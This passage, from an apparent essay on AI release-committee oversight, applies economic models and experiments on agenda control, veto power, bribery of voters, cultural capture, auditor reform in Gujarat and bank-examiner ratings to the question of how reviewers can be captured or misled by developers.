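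The 72% assumes the two learn independently, but the figure changes little without that assumption. It is 70% if she understands only cases he also understands, and 80% if she understands every case he misses. Treating knowledge as all-or-nothing is a bigger simplification, since a real reviewer usually knows something about a case.

The result depends most on the assumption that an uninformed reviewer prefers the proposer's plan to no plan. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge this in a footnote. Suppose a bad release would do ten times as much harm as a good one would do good. A reviewer who knows nothing else should approve only if she is at least about 91% sure that the release is good. If she is less sure, she can refuse until the developer proves that the plan is not one of the disastrous ones. Her veto is effective again, provided she can check the proof and the default is no release. She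 may still have to take the developer's word on which of the tolerable plans is best.

Overloading a reviewer transfers real authority to the proposer because her attention is limited. She investigates until the benefit of looking a little harder, (1 − *αe*)*B*, equals the added burden. If she handles *m* proposals, the burden depends on her total effort, *mE*, so each proposal gets less attention as *m* grows. Suppose she would learn the facts 60% of the time if she had a single release to review. With three releases and no change in the proposers' effort, she learns the facts about each only 20% of the time, and the share of cases in which she relies on the proposer doubles from 36% to 72%. A company could cause this by tripling its releases, without changing the committee's charter or membership.

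Aghion and Tirole find that a profit-seeking firm should always overload its managers to some degree, because a proposer works harder on his ideas when his superior is less likely to overrule him. They contrast this with cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing and more checking unambiguously improves behaviour. A safety review is more like the embezzlement case if the rules specify in advance which test results rule out a release. If the reviewer has to judge each plan as a whole, she depends more on the proposer's account of it.

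A short deadline also makes a cursory look more likely when the reviewer can start only after the proposal arrives and delay is harmful. A proposer may therefore gain by submitting late a plan the reviewer would dislike, so Aghion and Tirole suggest that lateness could be a reason for a closer look. Adding reviewers who share a goal may not help, because each gets only part of the benefit of checking and may leave the work to the others. Reviewers in separate bodies with different goals may have more reason to check for themselves.

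The number of refusals is a poor measure of how much control reviewers have because, as Aghion and Tirole point out, proposers don't submit plans they expect to fail. A committee that has never refused a release may have deterred people from submitting bad ones, or it may have read only the summaries. Aghion and Tirole suggest also looking at whose preferences the decisions match and whom people in the organisation try to win over.

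### Stopping the tests at the right moment

A reviewer can lose out even when she sees all the evidence. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an applicant who pays for research and publishes every result, but decides when to stop. He gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad.

Suppose releasing a good model is worth 1 to the reviewer and releasing a bad one is worth −3. She is indifferent between approving and rejecting when the chance that the model is good is 75%, since 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. The estimated chance starts at 50% and moves up or down with each test the developer runs. He stops testing and applies as soon as it reaches 75%, because further tests could only hurt his case. The reviewer then approves, even though rejecting would be just as good for her.

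If tests are free and nobody minds waiting, the developer keeps testing until the estimate reaches either 75% or zero. The reviewer then approves every good model and one in three bad ones. Out of twelve models, six good and six bad, she approves eight, two of them bad. Her total payoff is 6 × 1 − 2 × 3 = 0, the same as if she had refused all twelve, even though the developer hid nothing and she made no mistake. With full information she would have got 6.

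Replacing the reviewer can make this much worse. If her successor puts the harm from a bad release at 1.5 instead of 3, he breaks even at 60%, and the developer stops there. Two thirds of the bad models then get through. Henry and Ottaviani show that even a planner who gives full weight to the applicant's interests can sometimes do better by leaving the decision to a reviewer who ignores those interests, because the applicant then has to produce more evidence.

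The developer has this much power because he applies once and the reviewer must answer on the spot. If she can send him back for more tests, she will do so at 75%, where approval is worth nothing to her and she loses nothing by waiting. She can also announce a higher standard before the research begins. Henry and Ottaviani see a similar progression in American drug regulation. In the early twentieth century, companies could essentially decide when to start selling a drug. A 1938 law, passed after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, required them to submit safety data first, and the Food and Drug Administration gradually gained the power to demand more. After 1962 it could set standards before the trials started.

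If tests were free and nobody lost anything by waiting, there would be no bad approvals or mistaken rejections, whether the developer could force an immediate decision or the reviewer could keep asking for more tests. Real tests cost money, so a higher standard also leads developers to abandon more good products after a few discouraging results. Bad approvals are most common when the developer can force a decision, and mistaken rejections are most common when the reviewer can keep asking for more tests without having committed to a standard. The reviewer does best by committing to a standard above her break-even point but below the one she would insist on without a commitment. The developer then keeps testing longer, and both of them are better off.

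A strict veto can therefore do harm even if no faction controls it. When tests or delays are expensive enough, Henry and Ottaviani find that the developer and reviewer's combined payoff is highest if the developer can force an immediate decision. That total includes harm to third parties only if the reviewer counts it as her own loss. The argument for leniency is weaker if a release could injure people whom neither the developer nor the reviewer considers.

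The model also assumes honest reporting. The outcome would be the same if results were private, as long as the developer could prove what he disclosed and the reviewer could see how long he had been testing. If she couldn't see that, he could run many tests and show her only the favourable ones. Liability for bad releases, by contrast, would give him his own reason to keep testing.

### Persuading one member to persuade the rest

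A committee gives the proposer more options, because he can choose whom to inform. In *Consensus Building*, Caillaud and Tirole (2007) study how a proposer can pass information to a few key members whose support then sways the others. They call this a *persuasion cascade*.

In their model, each member either gains *G* from a project or loses *L*, and starts with a probability *p* of gaining. If the sponsor gives her a report, she can spend effort worth *c* to find out which. Take *G* = *L* = 10 and *c* = 2. A member acting alone approves without a report if *p* is at least *L*/(*G* + *L*), or 50%. If she has a report, she refuses without reading it when *p* is below *c*/*G*, or 20%, approves without reading it when *p* is above 1 − *c*/*L*, or 80%, and is willing to read it when *p* is in between.

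Suppose two members must both approve a project. Ana has a 60% chance of gaining from it and Ben has a 40% chance, and it benefits Ana whenever it benefits Ben. If the sponsor gives the report only to Ben, the project passes 40% of the time. If the sponsor gives it only to Ana, she learns that she benefits 60% of the time. Her support raises Ben's estimate of his own chances to 0.4/0.6, or 67%, so he agrees without reading the report. The project then passes 60% of the time, but harms Ben in a third of those cases.

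A cascade can even win over someone who would never have read the report. If Ana has a 25% chance of gaining from a project and Ben has a 15% chance, Ben would always refuse on his own. But once Ana has investigated and approved, Ben's estimate of his own chance rises to 60% and he agrees, so the project passes a quarter of the time. Caillaud and Tirole use this reasoning to show that adding a veto can sometimes help the sponsor.

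An enthusiast is much less useful to the sponsor. If Ana's chance of gaining were 90%, she would approve without reading, and Ben would learn nothing from her support. The best person to approach is the most favourable member who will still read the report and whose opinion can sway the member with the deciding vote. In the earlier five-member example, the head of security had the deciding vote, but a developer might do better to start with the company's lawyer if the head of security trusts the lawyer's judgement.

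The sponsor can do even better by keeping members unsure who has read the report. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a 40% chance of gaining from the project, and that chance rises to 70% for either one who learns that the other gains. If both know which one of them has read the report, the project passes 40% of the time. Now suppose the sponsor commits to a secret lottery that gives the report to Ana 36% of the time, to Ben 36% of the time, and otherwise to nobody. A member who doesn't receive it thinks the other probably did and is just willing to approve. The project then passes about 57% of the time, and in about half of those cases neither member has read the report. Ana and Ben could defeat the lottery by asking each other before the vote who has read the report.

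Cascades work only because the members' interests overlap. If Ben can't infer anything about his own gain from Ana's, her support won't persuade him, and if their interests conflict, it makes him more doubtful. A security specialist and a biologist who worry about different dangers are harder to persuade through each other than two specialists in the same field, though a committee with such different members will also approve fewer good projects. The sponsor also needs to control who gets the report. The model doesn't require deception, and Ben is right to learn from Ana, so a cascade alone is not evidence of capture.

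### Buying a committee for a few cents

Incentives can lead a committee to approve a proposal that every member knows is bad. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2007) shows how an outsider can control a committee's decision at no cost if he can reward decisive votes differently from other votes. Bribery is the extreme case, but the same logic applies to any reward an outsider can attach to a vote, including a promotion.

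Suppose three members decide by majority, and each would lose the equivalent of $1,000 if a release went ahead. The developer promises each of them one cent for a yes vote, plus $1,000 if that vote is decisive. If the other two members vote the same way, the third can't change the result and gains a cent by voting yes. If the other two split, a yes vote causes the $1,000 loss, but the developer covers it, so the member is still a cent ahead. Each member therefore does better by voting yes, however the others vote. When all three vote yes, no single vote is decisive, so the developer pays only three cents in total and the members lose the equivalent of $3,000.

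A single person with the same preferences would have demanded at least $1,000. The committee is cheaper to win over because each member can suffer the loss even after voting no. Talking beforehand doesn't help because each member still does better by voting yes, whatever the others promise. An investigator would find that the vote was unanimous and that almost no money had changed hands.

Dal Bó works out what happens when each of the scheme's conditions fails. If the developer can't see individual votes, he can pay only for the result, and he has to offer two members just over $1,000 each. He has to offer the same if he can see the votes but can pay only for a yes, whether or not it was decisive. Under a unanimity rule every yes vote is decisive, so he must compensate all three members, for a total of about $3,000. But unanimity makes refusals cheaper to buy, because someone who wants to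 block a release needs only one member.

Binding agreements among the members can also raise the price, and Dal Bó suggests that political parties may partly serve this purpose. Another remedy is to let members change the voting rule after they hear the offers. If any one of them can switch the committee to unanimity, the developer has to compensate everyone. But every member can then veto any proposal, including good ones.

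Whether votes should be secret depends on what members have to lose. Suppose a member who publicly votes for the bad release also loses $200 worth of reputation. The developer can then get three yes votes for about $600 by covering each member's loss. If the votes are secret and outsiders blame the whole committee for a bad decision, he has to pay two members $1,200 each, or $2,400 in total, which is four times as much. If the reputational loss is more than $2,000, public voting costs the developer as much as secret voting and also lets the public see whom to replace. Dal Bó recommends secrecy unless pressure on individual members is both strong and well informed.

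Minutes that record each vote by name may give a company's chief executive the information he needs for the scheme, even if the public never sees them. Members would also have to believe his promise about decisive votes, which would be strange to put in writing. The model has only one buyer. A rival who could also make offers would stop him from controlling the vote for free, although Dal Bó notes that he can still do so if making offers costs rivals even a little. Inspectors paid by the firms they inspect face a much simpler version of the problem, because their income may depend on giving the answer the firm wants.

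### Deference without a reward

In James Kwak's theory of cultural capture, an industry can influence regulators without bribes or hidden facts. He set out the theory in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013), a chapter in the book edited by Carpenter and Moss. In passages quoted by ProMarket, Kwak says regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people they regard as having higher status, and people they know socially. He argues that before the financial crisis the financial industry won over federal agencies partly by convincing them that deregulation was good for the public.

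Aghion and Tirole's equation suggests one way this could weaken a review. The benefit of checking is (1 − *αe*)*B*, and the reviewer has to guess *α*, which is how closely her interests match the proposer's. Suppose the true value is 0.5, but she puts it at 0.9 because the developer's staff went to her graduate school. If *e* is 0.9, the apparent benefit of checking falls from 0.55*B* to 0.19*B*, and she honestly decides that a close look is not worth her time.

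The theory of cultural capture depends on regulators giving more weight to who makes an argument than that person's expertise justifies. If they would have accepted the same argument from a stranger, the argument itself persuaded them. Kwak wrote in a 2013 post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, that the hard part was distinguishing cultural capture from plain ideology. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he conceded that regulatory decisions always have more than one sufficient explanation and that data on social ties are hard to find. The mechanism is plausible, but a shared background alone is weak evidence of it.

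### What distance costs

Keeping reviewers away from developers would limit many of these influences, but it would also deprive reviewers of information. An article in The Conversation argues that bank supervisors need a close and continuing relationship with banks to match and share expertise, which makes some cultural capture almost unavoidable. A report by CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, says it is hard to determine objectively whether such relationships are essential or corrupting.

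The formal models partly support this view. Caillaud and Tirole find that committee members never benefit from barring the sponsor from communicating with one of them if they are alike, or if they have more to gain from a good project than to lose from a bad one. Aghion and Tirole consider a proposer who can give the reviewer information that makes her investigation easier. He gains from doing so only if *β*, the share of his benefit that he keeps when she chooses, is greater than *e*, his chance of knowing which project he wants. If *e* = 0.9, he stays silent at *β* = 0.5 but shares the information at *β* = 0.95. A reviewer whom developers expect to be hostile may therefore learn less than one they trust, unless the rules compel disclosure.

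Whether closeness to the developer helps depends largely on what the reviewer gets from it. An engineer who shows her how to run the tests makes it easier for her to find things out for herself, including things the developer missed. If he tells her over lunch that the tests went well, he may only give her a reason not to run them.

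## Experiments on committees and on inspectors

Social scientists have tested several of these ideas experimentally. Most experiments had small groups vote or bargain in a laboratory, but one involved a real decision by a flying club, and another changed how pollution auditors worked at hundreds of Indian factories for two years.

### A flying club chooses its aircraft

In the 1970s, Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that was about to vote on how many aircraft to keep and which types. They designed the agenda to get the fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet. They used the episode in *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) to study how a procedure can shape a group's choice.

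A club can't easily vote on every possible fleet at once. Groups with many options usually narrow them down first, then choose among those that remain. Each narrowing vote splits the options into two sets and discards one, so whoever writes the questions decides how the options are split.

A made-up example shows why this works on people who vote as they please. Nine members must choose a fleet of small planes, large planes or a mixture.

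| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Small | Mixed | Large |
| 3 | Large | Mixed | Small |
| 2 | Mixed | Large | Small |

The mixture would beat small planes by 5 to 4 and large planes by 6 to 3. But suppose the club first votes on whether all the planes should be the same size. Seven members' favourite fleet is all one size, so they vote yes, which eliminates the mixture. Large planes then beat small ones by 5 to 4, and the club buys large planes even though six of its nine members prefer the mixture. If the first question had been whether to have any large planes at all, the mixture would have won.

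A release committee could fall into the same trap, even without the cycle in majority preferences that the earlier example with Ana, Ben and Chloe needed. Suppose two members want a full release, two want none, and one wants a limited release, which is everyone else's second choice. If the chair first asks whether a limited release is worth considering, the other four may say no. The fifth member then decides between full and none, although a limited release would have beaten either by 3 to 2.

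An agenda setter also has to guess how members will vote when a question covers several options. If the nine club members voted against whichever set contained their least favourite fleet, all nine would reject planes of a single size and the mixture would win at once. Plott and Levine (1978) allowed for both ways of voting in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* and tested the model on laboratory committees. They concluded that it seems possible, within a range of circumstances, to control a group's decision through the agenda alone, but that nobody yet knew the limits of that range.

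The flying club is weak evidence of the effect's size. It voted only once, so we can't know what it would have bought under another agenda, and the people running the test wanted a particular result. Information about other members' views would have made the trick harder. In the nine-member example, a straw poll would show that large planes beat small ones. Members could then see that the first vote was effectively between the mixture and large planes, and the mixture would win by 6 to 3. However, *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* argued that a chair who expects such foresight can sometimes get around it by writing a different agenda.

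### Agenda setters who had to bargain

Writing the questions is one form of agenda control. Another is being the only person who can make a proposal, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model of school budgets. The economist William Niskanen had made a similar assumption about government bureaus. In his theory, a bureau picks its favorite of the options the legislature prefers to the status quo, and a passive legislature accepts it.

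Eavey and Miller (1984), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, tested agenda control by giving one participant a monopoly over the proposals put to a voting group. The monopoly helped the people who held it, but they had to bargain with the voters and couldn't just impose their favourite option. Eavey and Miller took this as evidence for theories in which bureaus and legislatures negotiate, and against theories in which the legislature passively accepts what it is offered.

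The earlier example of the reviewer at 3 on the release line shows why voters might not be so passive. If she refuses a release at 6, she loses nothing, while the developer loses a great deal. If the offer annoys her or seems unfair, she may well refuse it. An offer of 5 leaves both of them better off than no release, and she is less likely to turn it down. People who refuse offers they slightly prefer to the status quo have a Ganghof sacrifice ratio below 1.

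The result is fairly reassuring for a safety committee, since it suggests that controlling the agenda isn't enough to control the decision as long as members are willing to say no. It is less reassuring if saying no could harm the member who does it. A laboratory participant who votes no gives up some money at most, but a committee member may be voting against the person who decides on her promotion.

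*Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control* (Eavey, 1987) used three-person committees to test whether letting a second group make proposals would break a monopoly on the agenda. It found that duplicating a bureau's functions was not enough. People who can propose do not necessarily want to compete. Dividing the agenda by subject has a related weakness. *Subcommittee Agenda Control* (Eavey and Miller, 1995) found that agenda setters with separate jurisdictions bargained with each other. If a company's product group sets the agenda on release dates and its security group sets the agenda on safeguards, the two may similarly trade an early date for a bigger security budget.

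### What a veto is worth

Bargaining theory predicts that a veto is very valuable. Winter (1994), in *Voting And Vetoing*, analysed committees that divide the benefits of a decision and found that members without a veto end up with nothing. The veto holder can play them off against each other, because a majority can't pass a decision without her but can usually do so without any one of the others.

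This changes if delay is costly. Suppose three people are dividing a sum of money. In each round, chance picks one of them to propose a division, which passes if two people accept it and the veto holder is one of them. If it fails, only a fraction *δ* of the money is left for the next round. Let *v* be the share the veto holder can expect at the start and *w* the share each of the others can expect. A third of the time the veto holder proposes, buys one vote for *δw* and keeps the rest. Otherwise somebody else proposes and has to offer her *δv*. So

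*v* = ⅓(1 − *δw*) + ⅔*δv*.

Since *v* + 2*w* = 1, this gives *v* = (2 − *δ*)/(6 − 5*δ*). If a failed round destroys no money, *δ* is 1 and the veto holder gets all of it, as in Winter's result. The table shows what happens when a failed round destroys 5% or 50% of the money.

| | 5% lost per round | 50% lost per round |
|---|---|---|
| Veto holder's expected share | 84% | 43% |
| Veto holder keeps, when proposing | 92% | 86% |
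| Another member keeps, when proposing | 20% | 79% |
| Any proposer keeps, if nobody has a veto | 68% | 83% |

A veto is therefore worth much more to someone who can wait. Winter considered curbing veto power by setting deadlines and by adding members who have no veto. In a safety review, a deadline could weaken a faction that was blocking releases for its own ends, but it would weaken an honest reviewer just as much.

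In an experiment on bargaining of this kind, Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010, *Veto power in committees*) compared committees with and without a veto player and varied the cost of delay. After a failed proposal, the money shrank by 50% in "urgent" committees and by 5% in the others, according to the summary of Sung's dissertation (*Dissertation abstract*).

Committees with a veto player took longer to agree, and so wasted more of the money. They also reached less consensus. The veto was especially valuable to a member who could also make proposals, and members without a veto were more willing to compromise than members with one. The simple theory doesn't predict the delays, because in the calculation above the first offer always passes, with or without a veto. Participants evidently disagreed about what a veto entitled its holder to, and some of them lost money as a result.

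Slow decisions and frequent deadlock on a real committee don't by themselves show that somebody has taken over a veto in order to block things, because both also appeared among laboratory participants who had no agenda beyond their own earnings. The experiment is less useful for judging whether a veto improves safety, since its participants were dividing money and no decision could be dangerous. It is more relevant to a veto holder who wants something other than safety, such as a larger budget for her own team, and can hold up a release until she gets it.

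Most committees also make more than one decision, and each decision becomes the starting point for the next. Nunnari's *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* studies a game in which the same group repeatedly divides a sum, and each agreement stays in force until a new one replaces it. The game always has an equilibrium in which the division shifts over time until the veto player has almost everything. When the players are impatient enough, the only division that lasts gives the veto player everything.

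Suppose Vera, who has a veto, starts with 40 out of 100, while Ana and Ben have 30 each. Vera proposes 65 for herself, 35 for Ana and nothing for Ben, and Ana votes yes because she gains 5. Next, Vera proposes 95 for herself, 5 for Ben and nothing for Ana. Ben, who now has nothing, votes yes because he also gains 5. Two votes have more than doubled Vera's share, and everyone who voted for a change gained from it at the time. The others cannot reverse this, because Vera can veto any division that gives her less. Nunnari's laboratory experiments with committees broadly supported the theory.

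Ana could have avoided this by looking one step ahead and protecting Ben's share. *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining* analyses a similar three-player game and shows that members without a veto protect each other if they are patient and start with large enough shares, so a veto holder can't always take everything. The comparable danger for a release committee is a series of small changes to its charter, each backed by some majority, that a single member can then stop anyone from reversing.

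Bargaining outcomes also depend on what each member gets if talks fail. *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2018) combines theory with experiments on bargaining that can break down, leaving each player with a fixed payoff. Under unanimity, the theory predicts that a player with a better fallback gets more. Under majority rule, a good fallback can hurt a player, because the others may prefer to form a majority with someone who will accept less. A reviewer who is content with no release therefore has a strong position if her consent is essential, but if it is not, the developer may look for votes elsewhere.

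### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

While the committee experiments studied people who make decisions, a much larger experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat studied people who supply the facts. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to change who chose, paid and checked its environmental auditors.

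Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who was supposed to visit three times and measure pollutants in the air and water. As safeguards, auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

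Plants under the old system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it still had formal authority, including the power to close a plant, but the audits no longer gave it the knowledge to use that authority well.

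The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a reformed system and left the other 240 as a control group, whose plants went on hiring their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
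- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the original visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of control plants, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes in both groups.

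Auditors at control plants reported 93% of readings for particulates (the soot and dust from boiler chimneys) as within the legal limit. Some 73% of their readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the repeat visits, only 19% of readings fell in that band and 59% were over the limit. Duflo and colleagues considered two other explanations for the cluster. Plants might have been cleaning up just enough to comply, or industry might have captured the regulator and got the limit set at a level it could barely meet. In either case, the repeat readings should also have clustered just below the limit, but they did not.

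Across all the pollutants, 56% of repeat readings at control plants were within the limits, but auditors reported a figure about 29 percentage points higher. The reform cut this excess by 23 points, or roughly 80%. Some false reporting continued under the reform, as 39% of auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

Nine audit firms worked for both groups of plants in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the reformed plants than at the others. This comparison is less conclusive when it also accounts for the repeat readings, because the sample is much smaller. Still, it is hard to attribute the main result to the reform attracting more honest firms. An investigator looking for dishonest auditors under the old system would have found plenty,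 but replacing them would probably have achieved little, since plants could have hired the replacements on the same terms.

About six months after the last audits, survey teams also found that pollution at the reformed plants averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the control plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty control plants accounted for part of the average difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

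The proportion of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones and many remained over the limit. These plants probably cleaned up because they had the most to fear from honest reports. Closure warnings and orders to cut off utilities made up under 10% of the regulator's responses when its inspectors found pollution at less than 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% when they found it above ten times the limit. If the regulator had never punished anyone, better audits might not have reduced pollution.

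The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the reform group got the whole package. The 473 plants were too few to test the parts separately. Some parts would also make little sense alone. If a central fund pays the auditors but plants still choose them, a reputation for leniency still brings in work. If auditors are paid more but nobody checks their work, they could keep inventing numbers.

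The pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants declined through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when accuracy pay began. Audit firms also reported more accurately on control plants after a recent repeat visit to one of their clients, which suggests that the checks had an effect of their own. But neither finding comes from a randomised comparison, so something else could have changed at the same time.

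A rough estimate put the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300. Duflo and colleagues call these numbers far from definitive, partly because the estimate left out some of what plants spent on reducing pollution. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator issued new guidelines in 2015 that required auditors to be assigned at random. Duflo and colleagues belong to J-PAL, a research network. The experiment ran for only two years, so it doesn't show whether the gains would last. With more time, the people doing the repeat readings might have started colluding with the auditors.

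### From factories and laboratories to a safety committee

The Gujarat result applies best to the people who test a model before the release committee meets. If the developer chooses them, pays them and decides whether to hire them again, they have much the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat had. But random assignment is harder to copy, because Gujarat had dozens of audit firms able to do roughly the same job, while a company releasing an advanced AI model may find only a few teams competent to test it.

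High stakes also make random checks less useful. A 20% chance of a repeat visit can keep an auditor honest when they submit hundreds of readings and no single false one would be a disaster. But if a committee makes five release decisions a year and each has a 20% chance of being rechecked, there is about a one in three chance that none will be. If one false report could lead to catastrophic harm, it would make more sense to recheck every release, which is practical when there are only five.

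Working together for years can help or hurt oversight. Laboratory committees soon break up, so their members have little time to build a reputation or trade favours, while members of a safety committee have time for both. In Gujarat, the prospect of repeat business helped corrupt the audits. But Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields where it takes time to learn a client's affairs, such as financial auditing. AI testing is probably such a field, and an assignment of several years that the developer can't cut short would let testers learn the systems without having to please anyone to keep the work.

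The comparison is weakest where testing depends on expert judgement. Two teams with the same instruments can measure the same chimney and get similar numbers, so a large gap suggests that somebody cheated or made a mistake. Some AI tests are like this, such as counting how often a model helps with a fixed list of dangerous requests. But two honest experts can study the same results and disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release. Paying testers to match a second team's figures makes sense for the counting, but if a company paid them to match that team's overall judgement, they would have a reason to guess the other team's conclusion and keep any unusual worries to themselves.

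## Statistical studies: telling capture from honest disagreement

In Gujarat, a second reading from the same chimney could show that a report was false. Most safety decisions can't be checked this way, so researchers look for signs of capture across many decisions. A reviewer's approval rate is the easiest thing to measure, but it provides little evidence of capture on its own.

### What a clean record is worth

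If the release committee has approved every model so far, a faction may control it. The same record could also arise because the developer holds back models it expects to fail, as Aghion and Tirole's proposers do, or because the testing team caught the bad ones early and got the developer to fix them before the vote.

If an honest committee would approve 90% of the models it sees, and each decision is independent, the chance that it approves *n* models in a row is 0.9 to the power *n*. The table compares this committee with an honest one that approves 98%.

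| Approvals in a row | Time needed at five releases a year | Chance if an honest committee approves 90% | Chance if it approves 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 year | 59% | 90% |
| 20 | 4 years | 12% | 67% |
| 60 | 12 years | 0.2% | 30% |

Suppose a faction controls one committee in ten, and a captured committee approves everything. If honest committees approve 90% of models, the chance that a given committee is captured is 48% after 20 straight approvals and 98% after 60. If honest committees approve 98%, the chance after 60 is only 27%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how often an honest committee would refuse, which outsiders seldom know. Fixing models before the vote could by itself raise an honest committee's approval rate from 90% to 98%, since a committee that would have refused 10% of models refuses only 2% if the testing team gets four out of five bad ones fixed first.

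The reason for examining this committee also matters. Among 100 honest committees that each approve 90% of models, about 12 would approve all of their first 20, and those 12 are the most likely to attract suspicion.

A run of refusals looks odd much sooner. The committee that approves 90% of models would refuse three in a row only once in a thousand times if its decisions were independent. But they may not be independent, since a developer who submits three versions of a model with the same flaw should expect three refusals.

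### Carpenter's standard of proof

In the introduction to their book, Carpenter and Moss argue that a claim of capture should include a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one that evidence or argument could show to be wrong. It should also include evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

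Anyone accusing the product managers of capturing the release committee would therefore have to state the committee's purpose precisely enough that others could disagree. They would also have to show that the committee had become more lenient about the same test results, and identify something the managers did to cause this, such as lobbying the chief executive to replace a cautious member.

Few published claims of capture rule out other explanations. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, call the literature's standards of evidence "rather low". Researchers have long found that agencies' decisions correlate with what the industry wanted, but this correlation could also arise because a regulator gives reasonable weight to some other feature of the firms, or because the public and the industry want the same thing.

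One common shortcut is to look at who gained from a policy and infer that it was meant to benefit them. George Stigler, the economist behind the best-known theory of capture, recommended deducing a policy's intended effects from its actual effects. Another economist, Roger Noll, pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some.

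Carpenter and Moss give an example from American workplace safety. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the cotton dust limits once they complied with them. He presumed that the cost of compliance was now keeping new competitors out. That may be right, but rules also survive because of inertia, gridlock in Congress, or public support.

Evidence of intent is usually missing. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the American airline business, probably comes closest to meeting their standard, but even there they find it hard to prove what the airlines did and intended. They accept that such a demanding standard will miss some real capture, because they think false diagnoses are far more common. That is sensible for a scholar writing history, but when a committee's next mistake could be catastrophic,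 much weaker evidence could justify having someone else review the decision, even though it would not justify an accusation.

Complaints from people who lost are weak evidence too. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, asked interest groups about 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration, giving them all the same definition of capture. Groups involved in the same decision still disagreed about whether the definition fitted, and those that had achieved less of what they wanted were more likely to say that it did. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* finds no accepted standard for settling such disputes, including whether a single slightly weakened rule or a single skipped inspection would be enough to count as capture.

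### Two examiners for the same bank

Comparing two reviewers' decisions is more useful than looking at a raw approval rate, provided both reviewers face the same cases. American banking law makes such a comparison possible. State-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and since the mid-1990s the two have taken turns examining many of these banks, every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. Each examination produces a rating from 1 (best) to 5, which affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it can merge or open branches.

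*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares about 45,000 of these ratings, covering 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. State and federal supervisors took turns examining each bank on a fixed schedule, regardless of its health, so the researchers could compare the ratings that both gave the same bank. This avoided the bias that would arise if weak banks sought out lenient supervisors. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination were in the rotation, so the results do not show how the two supervisors treated banks already in trouble.

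On average, federal examiners rated the same bank 0.095 points worse than state examiners did. Because ratings seldom change, that gap is about a third of the typical variation in one bank's rating over time. Federal examiners made 62% of the 5,946 downgrades, and 69% of those that took a bank to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the score for the quality of management, which probably leaves the most room for discretion.

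None of this shows who was right, but three other findings by Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the state examiners were too soft, rather than the federal examiners too harsh. Banks that federal examiners had treated more toughly than state examiners were more likely to get into serious trouble later, with a one-standard-deviation increase in the gap associated with a 40% higher likelihood. States with larger gaps also had more bank failures, and banks did not lend less during federal turns. Agarwal and colleagues concede that these patterns don't prove that leniency caused the failures.

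Why were they? Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations.

- State supervisors may worry more about local jobs and lending. The gap was about 50% larger where unemployment was one standard deviation higher.
- They may lack resources. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal ratings.
- Banks may have captured them. The gap had no clear relationship with convictions of state officials for corruption or with rankings of a state's integrity laws. Examiners in the lenient states were also *less* likely to move on to jobs in finance, the opposite of what a revolving door would predict.

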